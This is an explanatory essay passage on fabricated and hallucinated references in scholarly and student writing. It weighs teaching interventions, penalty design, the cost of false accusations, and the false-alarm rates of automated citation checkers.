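There is little good evidence that teaching improves students' judgement of references. In the chemistry assignment that the University of Michigan Library described, a librarian taught students how to look up references, yet about half of the final essays still had at least one reference with fabricated details. We can't tell from the published results how much the lesson helped, because they include no comparison class that went without it.

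Lighter interventions had mixed results. Reminders to reflect led students using Perplexity to explore more topics but did not clearly increase the number of sources they opened. A video warning students that easy-to-read texts can seem too convincing did not make them find plain-language summaries less credible. Neither experiment measured whether students could catch a fabricated or unsupported citation.

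A better trial would randomly assign students to receive the lesson, then give everyone the same mixture of sound, fabricated and unsupported references. It would have to count both the errors students catch and the sound references they reject, or students who had learned to distrust everything would get the best scores. Testing them again a few months later, on an assignment that doesn't mention checking, would show whether the habit lasted.

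Even a lesson that works could leave students overconfident. Students who have learned to search for a paper's title may think they can also judge whether the paper supports a claim, but that takes knowledge of the subject.

### The case against heavy penalties and universal checks

An accusation can do harm even if investigators later drop it. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references. She denied fabricating any and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references*. People made such mistakes long before chatbots, and researchers told *Nature* that human and machine errors often overlap.

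Penalties can also fall on people who did nothing careless. ArXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper, so if one person fails to check a reference, all the co-authors could in principle lose access for a year. This gives co-authors a reason to check one another's work, but a junior researcher may have little power to question a senior colleague's references.

Heavy penalties also deter people only if they expect someone to catch them. Suppose an author would rather lose 200 hours of work than suffer a retraction, and journals act on 1.6% of affected papers, as they had by the time of the *Lancet* audit. The expected penalty is

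0.016 × 200 = 3.2 hours.

Now suppose that a journal checks every submission, catches 90% of the papers with fabricated references and simply returns them, which costs the author four hours. The expected penalty is

0.9 × 4 = 3.6 hours.

All these numbers except the 1.6% are invented, and real authors don't calculate so precisely. But the example shows how a mild penalty that authors expect may deter them as much as a severe one that is rarely imposed. The mild penalty also does less damage when the software is wrong.

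The work of checking every submission depends mostly on the number of false alarms. CiteVerifier flagged about 4.5 references per 100 papers, which would be roughly 240 for a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 (5,287 papers). Sixteen people took about a month to review 2,530 flags for Xu and colleagues. If they worked full time, one person might review 240 in a month and a half, which is a lot for a volunteer but manageable for a large conference. At HalluCiteChecker's rate of false alarms, the same conference would have to clear about 58,000 good references, too many to review by hand.

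Real works that are missing from databases are a harder problem. Xu and colleagues' list of invalid references that recurred across papers includes "Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game", which seven papers cited. This appears to be a real article that the mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published in Russian in 1962 and that later appeared in English. The researchers may have rejected only its title, which can vary with the translation, but the difference between a wrong title and a made-up article would matter to an author facing a ban.

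Scholars who cite archives, old books or works in languages that catalogues cover poorly would be most likely to face false accusations. Before imposing a penalty, an editor could ask the author for a copy of the work or a photograph of its first page. An author who has read the work can usually provide one.
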